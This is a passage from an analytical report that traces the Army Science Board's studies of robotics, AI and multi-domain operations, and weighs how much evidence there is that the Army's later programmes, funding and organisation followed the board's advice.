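On its visits, the 2018 study team talked to the Army's missile and network teams and found that both had left the same serious gap in the plans for long-range missiles. The Army had set up a separate team for each of its modernisation priorities. The missile team was not recommending a munition that could receive a new target position in flight, and the network team was not recommending links that would connect aircraft and satellites to the missile's command centre or to the missile itself. A missile built to these plans could miss any target that moved after launch.

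Visits can also reveal institutional habits, which experienced insiders are probably better placed to notice than experimenters are. The 2018 team reported that civilian agencies had long been reluctant to join military exercises, and that each service's culture favoured its own capabilities. It wanted promotions and assignments to reward officers for working across services. It singled out mid-level leaders because it reasoned that junior staff follow their seniors and the most senior officers already have more experience of joint work.

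To find out whether a human-machine team performs better, researchers would have soldiers carry out the same mission with and without the machines. They would record how long each group took, which targets it missed or misidentified, and how many soldiers and vehicles it lost. They would vary the order so that practice did not favour one arrangement, and repeat the trial with jamming and with tired crews. The machines could improve or worsen performance, because a machine that finds targets quickly may also distract its operator or lead the operator to accept its mistakes. Experts can suggest what to measure, but their opinions cannot replace test results. According to the 2017 team, very little realistic experimentation had taken place, so even the best-informed hosts had few results to share.

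Most of the 2018 visits were to headquarters, laboratories and intelligence agencies. Team members also attended one exercise in which soldiers tried prototype electronic and cyber equipment. In May 2018 they visited the chipmaker NVIDIA, the only company with its own entry in the list of visits. One of their prepared questions was how introducing NVIDIA's AI platforms would change vehicles in 10 and 20 years. The company's researchers knew far more about deep learning than most of the Army did, but they also had products to sell. The team balanced this with visits to Georgia Tech and to the Army and Air Force research laboratories, where it discussed robotics, autonomy and machine learning.

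Another weakness is how the 2018 team confirmed the 2017 study, on which most of its members had served. The team sent nearly all its hosts the 2017 briefing or final report before visiting, used the meetings to present the study and hear reactions, and then concluded that the feedback had "validated" the study's findings and recommendations. The reactions show that informed people found the study plausible, but they are weak evidence that it was right, because the hosts were responding to conclusions they had already been given and many worked for organisations that were developing the concept. The red team may have corrected for some of this. Outsiders have little chance to check, because most of the discussions took place at the Secret level and several at a higher one.

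### Notices and news reports

There is much less public evidence about several other studies. The 2017 team listed the board's 2015 aviation study among four earlier studies that were particularly relevant to its work. The aviation report does not appear to be public, and the list does not show what the board advised about uncrewed aircraft.

Inside Defense reported on a study in which the board urged the Army to place "big bets" on new capabilities. The board wanted sustained, long-term investment in manned-unmanned teaming for ground forces. It also wanted new payloads, longer-range precision munitions and a redesign of the Army. The study may be "The Future Character of Warfare and Required Capabilities", a classified study that the board scheduled for the same closed session in July 2017 as the multi-domain report, but the only link is their similar subject. The news report does not give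 the board's evidence or the amount of investment it wanted.

In 2018 the board also had a study on manned-unmanned teaming. According to Inside Defense, the team was to recommend ways to coordinate research on sensors, communications and AI so that it would produce usable capabilities for ground and air forces together. Coordination matters because even excellent sensors are of little use to a robot without communications and software to match. The recommendations were due that autumn, but no final report appears to be public.

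The study closest to the subject of AI was "Battlefield Uses of Artificial Intelligence". Inside Defense's *Army Science Board conducting study of AI on the battlefield* (2019) gives its three objectives, taken from a notice that the board issued in January 2019 to gather information from outside:

- identify battlefield functions in which AI could improve operational and tactical performance;
- identify technical, policy, cultural and other challenges and opportunities peculiar to the Army's use of AI;
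- recommend how the Army could draw on the AI work of industry, laboratories and universities.

The notice explained why the Army was asking. Researchers had worked on AI for more than 50 years, and limited military applications had existed for decades. Better algorithms, better processors and very large data sets had since led industry to invest heavily in uses from internet search to self-driving vehicles. The board hoped to finish by the end of 2019.

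Experts are well suited to the second and third objectives, which concern the Army's rules and habits, and the state of work elsewhere. The first is harder for them. They can name functions where AI might help, such as sorting images, but trials with soldiers are needed to show whether it improves performance there. The board does not appear to have published a final report, so its conclusions on data, testing and the decisions people should keep for themselves are not on the public record.

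The board did publicly release its later study of combat vehicles. Army Secretary Mark Esper started the study in 2019, and Inside Defense listed its aims as examining new threats to armoured vehicles, understanding how to design future ones and recommending investments. These aims do not mention AI or autonomy, although the board's 2019 armour study had left robots to a later phase. The study dates from fiscal year 2020, but the board scheduled its open-session presentation for 20 July 2023 and released the report on 31 August, according to Inside Defense's *ASB report on 2040 battlefield and implications for 5GCV* (2023). The suspension of 2021 probably accounts for part of the delay. Three years is a long delay for a study of future technology, and AI in particular changed a great deal between 2020 and 2023.

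The board put two studies on Army command systems and combat readiness to a vote on 30 January 2025. PolicyRisk's summary of the meeting notice does not mention AI or autonomy, so there is no basis for counting either study as part of the board's work on those subjects.

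## What the Army did after the advice

The 2016 robotics study is the best test of the board's influence because its two recommendations specified actions for particular officials to take. The Army took some of those actions over the next eight years. But it had its own robotics plans before the board began work, so the advice did not necessarily cause those actions.

Evidence that the board's advice influenced the Army comes in three grades. A *citation*, in which an Army document or official gives the advice as a reason for acting, would be strong evidence. A *match in sequence*, in which the Army did something specific that the board had advised and started after the board's vote, is weaker. A *resemblance* is weaker still, because the Army had already started or because the advice was broad enough to fit many different actions.

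There is no known citation of any of the 2016 recommendations, but congressional testimony, an audit or the Army's reply to Hegseth's 2025 review may contain one.

| Recommendation | What followed | Outcome | Evidence of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order from the Chief of Staff | The Army promised a robotics order, but none appears to be public | Cannot be traced | Resemblance |
| Central advocate | A robotics division on the Army staff from June 2023 | Partly happened | Match in sequence |
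| Requirements committee | A general requirements document in 2018 and a board of senior leaders by 2024 | Partly happened | Match in sequence |
| Campaign of learning | War games and trials with substitute vehicles | Partly happened | Resemblance |
| Counter-armour vehicle | The Robotic Combat Vehicle, whose heavy version the Army dropped | Partly happened | Match in sequence |
| Loitering aircraft | Several programmes for small expendable aircraft | Partly happened | Resemblance |
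| Open architecture | Common Army standards, and vehicle software with its own approval | Partly happened | Resemblance for the standards, match in sequence for the software |
| Simulation toolset | No public programme of the kind described | Cannot be traced | None |

### The strategy and the missing order

The Army released its robotics strategy in March 2017, two months after the board's final report. U.S. Army's *'Mad scientists' discuss emerging tech as Army releases strategy on robots* describes a 30-page document with five objectives, including better awareness of the battlefield and lighter loads for soldiers. The Army had started work on the strategy long before the board's report, although the dates suggest a link. In April 2015, nine months before Fanning ordered the board's study, an officer at the Army Capabilities Integration Center predicted that the strategy would appear in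 January 2016, according to U.S. Army's *Lethality expert* (2015). Defense News' *Army Putting Finishing Touches on Robotics and Autonomous Systems Strategy* (2016) reported that the center's director, Lieutenant General H. R. McMaster, later said it was in the final stages of editing. He spoke at a symposium usually held in March, so most of the text probably existed before the board voted in July.

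A draft of the strategy from the U.S. Army (2016) is dated 30 September, nine weeks after the vote. It quotes the Defense Science Board's study of autonomy but does not name the Army Science Board. A later U.S. Army version, with a foreword by the Vice Chief of Staff, also omits the board from its reference list, though it lists the Army's own 2009 robotics white paper and January 2015 study of uncrewed ground systems. In the foreword to the published strategy, quoted in C4ISRNET's *Robots are here to stay in the Army, says report* (2017), the Army tied the document to the National Military Strategy of 2015. Unless the Army added a citation in the last edit, the strategy resembles the board's advice but does not cite it.

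The Army's September draft and the board's report define autonomy in almost the same words. The draft came out more than three months before the report, and the board had borrowed its definitions from others, so the similarity could come from a common source rather than from the board's influence on the Army.

The board may have taken some of its ideas from the Army. In a briefing on why the Army needed a robotics strategy, Robert Sadowski pointed to a 2014 study by Training and Doctrine Command. He also noted that the Army had bought most of its robots with temporary war funding, and argued that it must move them into programs of record to keep the capability. The board made much the same complaint about programs of record, and its report lists a Bob Sadowski, apparently the same man, as an adviser to the study team.

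The board and the Army also differed on what to do first. The board thought its armed ground vehicle could enter service fairly soon because soldiers would steer it by remote control. In the draft, the Army put improving situational awareness and lightening soldiers' loads first, convoys next, and uncrewed combat vehicles last, with the first of these vehicles arriving between 2021 and 2030. It considered driving off-road without a human the hardest technical problem for such vehicles.

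Both versions end with a promise of an execution order for robotics once the strategy is out, which is the closest the Army came to the order that the board wanted from the Chief of Staff. The board had named the same instrument in July, but this one was meant to implement the Army's strategy, and the Army routinely uses such orders to turn plans into tasks. No order appears to be public. By the spring of 2018 the staff were writing a roadmap instead. Major Mike Dvorak, the robotics branch chief at the Capabilities Integration Center, told Lee (2018) that the strategy had been "pretty broad" and did not specify which capabilities the Army would get, or when.

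### An advocate and more money

The board had blamed the Army's slow progress partly on scattered authority, and little had changed by April 2018. *Army Unmanned Systems Roadmap Through 2035* (Dvorak, 2018) listed the state of each robotics requirement at that time. Five organisations were writing the requirements, including the manoeuvre and sustainment schools and the bomb-disposal community. At about the same time, Stuart Hatfield suggested bringing back a joint robotics office with the other services. He was the robotics branch chief in the Army's G-8, the staff office that matches money to programmes.

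Robotics did gain senior supporters. Army Secretary Mark Esper said in June 2018 that he wanted to begin fielding robotic vehicles by 2028 (Defense One, *Army aims for robot vehicles on the battlefield by 2028*, 2018). The programme for a 2019 robotics conference by NDIA (2019), a defence industry association, lists Helen Greiner as the Army's expert for robotics, autonomy and AI in the acquisition chief's office. Greiner was a prominent specialist, but advising the acquisition chief is a narrower job than promoting robotics across the Army.

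A closer match to the board's advice came on 1 June 2023, when the G-8 set up a Human-Machine Integration Division with Hatfield as its chief. The board had complained that nobody argued for robots when the Army allocated funds, and the new division does this. *Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS)* (Hatfield, 2024) names 21 organisations that the division works with, so it coordinates more than it commands. The division grew out of a branch that had existed since at least 2018. It was created seven years after the board's vote and may well have had other causes. One possible cause is the Army's wider reorganisation. *Army Directive 2017-33 (Enabling the Army Modernization Task Force)* (U.S. Army, 2017) records that in October 2017 the Secretary of the Army had a task force look for ways to bring the whole modernisation process "under one roof". Since the Army was unifying authority over all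 new equipment, it did not need separate advice to do the same for robots.

The budget figures are the easiest to misread, because the rise in robotics funding looks less like a response to the board when viewed over a longer period. In June 2018 the Army's director of force development said that robotics funding for development and procurement had gone from $120 million in fiscal 2017 to about $320 million in the request for fiscal 2019. *Army Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) Modernization Portfolio* (Hatfield, 2019) presented the longer series that October.

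| Fiscal year | Robotics funding | Stage of the board's study |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $20 million | Not yet ordered |
| 2015 | $17 million | Not yet ordered |
| 2016 | $113 million | Year began three months before the order |
| 2017 | $120 million | Request reached Congress before the vote |
| 2018 | $171 million | First request after the vote |
| 2019 | $294 million | After the final report |
| 2020 | $317 million (requested) | After the final report |

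The largest proportional rise, more than sixfold, came in fiscal 2016, before anyone had asked the board for advice. Later growth was larger in dollars and came after the vote. The 2019 figure is a revision of the $327 million reported six months earlier in *Army Robotic and Autonomous Systems (RAS) Portfolio* (Hatfield, 2019).

Most of the new money did not go to the kind of machine the board had designed. In fiscal 2019 the Army had six robotics programmes in production: two small drones, three ground robots for jobs such as bomb disposal, and a vehicle that carries an infantry squad's equipment. The Army had approved the requirements for some of these before the board reported.

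Two changes fit the advice better. The board had found that robots were getting stuck between research and programs of record, and in May 2017 the Army asked for $39.6 million for a budget line that had been empty for the two previous years. According to the U.S. Army's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017), the line was meant to help robotics technology make that transition. Then, in late 2017 and early 2018, senior leaders moved about $1 billion in the plan for fiscal 2020 to 2024 towards gaps in manned-unmanned teaming. Kevin Mills, who worked on robotics at the Army's ground vehicle research centre, told Lee that in his career such a shift had been "unheard of". It overcame the resistance to reallocating funds that the board had described. Both changes came after the advice, but they may not have resulted from it, because the Army was revising its priorities for all kinds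 of equipment in the same months.

### Requirements before experiments

There is no public record of the committee that was to turn experimental results into requirements, but the Army did produce a general requirements document. In April 2018 it was on its way to the four-star generals of the Army Requirements Oversight Council for a decision on paper, and it is dated 14 December 2018. The Army had wanted such a document before the board did. Dvorak said that the Army had previously had no baseline documents for robotics and that an attempt nine years earlier had failed because "the timing wasn't right".

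The Army also worked in a different order from the one the board proposed. It finished the general document before soldiers had tried the substitute combat vehicles planned for fiscal 2020, so those trials cannot have shaped it. The Robotic Combat Vehicle came closer to the board's sequence, since the council approved its first, abbreviated requirement only in April 2022. By 2024 Army Futures Command also had a board of directors for human-machine integration, made up of senior leaders, which does some of what the Army Science Board had wanted from a committee.

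One passage of the 2018 document addresses the distrust among soldiers that the board had reported. It defines *assured control* as reasonable confidence that a robot will perform as designed and directed. If the operator loses control because of a broken link, a cyber-attack or a software fault, the robot should make itself inert, return to base or let people recover it safely. The board had suggested that a damaged robot might shut down or return to a safe place. But in 2016 drones already flew home when they lost their link, so the Army did not need to get the idea from the board.

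### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

In March 2017, two months after the board's report, the Army had a three-stage draft plan for a "Robotic Wingman", an armed robot that would fight beside crewed vehicles. Dvorak (2017), in *Robotic and Autonomous Systems Strategy*, gave the stages:

- From 2016 to 2023, engineers would mostly use remote control on old M113 armoured carriers or Humvees.
- From 2023 to 2035, existing combat vehicles would follow a leader, drive between set points and avoid obstacles.
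- From 2035 to 2045, a purpose-built vehicle would navigate by itself while soldiers still controlled its weapons remotely.

The board had also wanted to begin with substitutes and finish with a purpose-built machine. But the Army dated its first stage from 2016, so the work may have begun before the July vote. Starting with cheap substitutes is also ordinary engineering practice. The Army already used the phrase "campaign of learning" for its general cycle of war games, experiments and assessments. In 2018 its annual series of war games, Unified Quest, examined what robots could do in each part of a future battlefield and where they would be vulnerable. The Chief of Staff, General Mark Milley, was able to comment on the results, which gave the Army's top leader some of the exposure the board had called for.

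Dvorak's notes on the Wingman also describe problems with remote control, and relying on it was the weakest part of the board's design. Signal delay made remote driving and aiming difficult, and an operator could see much less through a few cameras than a crew could. The controls and sensors limited the vehicle to about 20 to 25 miles per hour. The Army concluded that even the weapon station would need some automation to cope with the delay.

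The Army's plans for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, the Wingman's successor, matched the board's advice in more detail than anything else the Army did later. In Hatfield's slides of April 2019, the light version weighed less than 7 tons, the medium about 10 and the heavy about 20. The heavy version was the closest to the board's 25-ton design. This version's own direct-fire weapons were meant to defeat all of the most dangerous class of threats, and one C-17 could carry two of the vehicles. The Army planned to control the robots in pairs from a crewed vehicle, as the board had suggested.

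The Army's plans also differed from the board's proposal. The board wanted a vehicle that a commander could accept losing, but the Army treated only its light version as attritable and called the heavy one "non-expendable". The board meant its robot for Stryker brigades, which lacked tanks, whereas the Army planned to put its robots in armoured brigades, which already had tanks. Army engineers at TARDEC had drawn the board's point design, so the idea could have reached the new programme through them without anyone reading the report.

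The Army also worked out the staffing that the board had left open. In the draft organisation that Hatfield showed in October 2019, a tank platoon of 16 soldiers in four tanks would become one of 12 soldiers with two control vehicles and four robots. That is six soldiers per control vehicle, enough for two to crew it and two to operate each of its two robots. The platoon would need a quarter fewer soldiers, not counting any extra mechanics.

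According to Defense Daily's *Army Releases Development Plan For Robotic Combat Vehicle*, the Army planned to establish a program of record for the light vehicle in fiscal 2020 and decide on production in fiscal 2023. Osborn's *Soldier-Controlled Autonomous Robots Call for Fires in Test, Attack Targets* describes one of the Army's experiments, in which four converted M113s scouted, called for artillery fire and attacked targets when people told them to, while the soldiers stayed under cover.

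The production timetable slipped. In July 2024 the full requirement was still unfinished and the Army had not decided how many vehicles to buy. The heavy version was no longer in the portfolio, which left one chassis that could carry a light or a medium payload. The Army cancelled the programme in 2025. The board's argument had depended on the robot being cheap enough to lose. That became harder to defend once small attack drones could destroy a vehicle costing millions of dollars for a tiny fraction of its price.

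### Expendable aircraft

The Army has moved further towards the board's other design, the small loitering aircraft. Hatfield's 2024 slides list Launched Effects, small uncrewed aircraft that helicopters or ground vehicles can send ahead for tasks such as scouting or jamming. They also list a family of loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. The board had also imagined electronic and explosive payloads.

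No public document connects these programmes to the 2016 design. Army Futures Command approved its directed requirement for loitering munitions in December 2022, ten months into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where both sides were using such weapons. The war is a more likely cause of the programmes than the 2016 report is.

### Shared software and simulation

Work on the open architecture had already begun when the board voted, and the Army's September 2016 draft described a robot controller that the Army was developing with the Navy and Marine Corps. Army slides from an April 2018 NDIA conference described three more pieces: a standard for connecting a robot's main parts, a reference architecture for self-driving ground vehicles, and a military version of ROS, a widely used open-source framework for robot software. These are progress towards the board's goal, but they are mainly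 Army standards for ground vehicles, and in 2024 Hatfield still counted developing and maintaining open standards among the Army's challenges.

The board had also wanted to keep decision software separate from the vehicle. In February 2022 the Army approved a software pathway for the Robotic Combat Vehicle, two months before it approved the vehicle's requirement. In April it approved another for software to command robots in general. Both approvals came after the advice and match it, but they used an acquisition pathway that the Pentagon had created in 2020 for all kinds of software, from payroll to missiles.

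There is no public record of the Army developing the simulation toolset. The Army has been building a Synthetic Training Environment, and Hatfield's division manages its funding, but it is meant to train soldiers and their units, not to predict how robots will behave. Eight years after the board's vote, Hatfield still listed trust in increasingly autonomous weapons as an obstacle, along with testing, money and a risk-averse culture. The board had listed most of these too.

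### The AI task force and other advisers

The Army set up a task force on artificial intelligence on 2 October 2018. The board's study of AI on the battlefield cannot have caused this, because the board was still asking outsiders for information in January 2019. Its multi-domain study may have influenced the decision, since eleven weeks before the task force began, the board had voted to recommend that the Army develop and field AI. However, that advice covered almost everything the Army does, and the Pentagon had created its own Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in June, so the task force's resemblance to the advice does not show that one led to the other.

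The Army also gets technical advice from outside the board. In June 2025 it commissioned four technology executives, from companies including Palantir, Meta and OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels in a Reserve unit called Detachment 201. As officers, they can advise commanders directly, without the terms of reference, full board vote or written report that a Science Board study requires, so their influence will be even harder for outsiders to trace than the board's.
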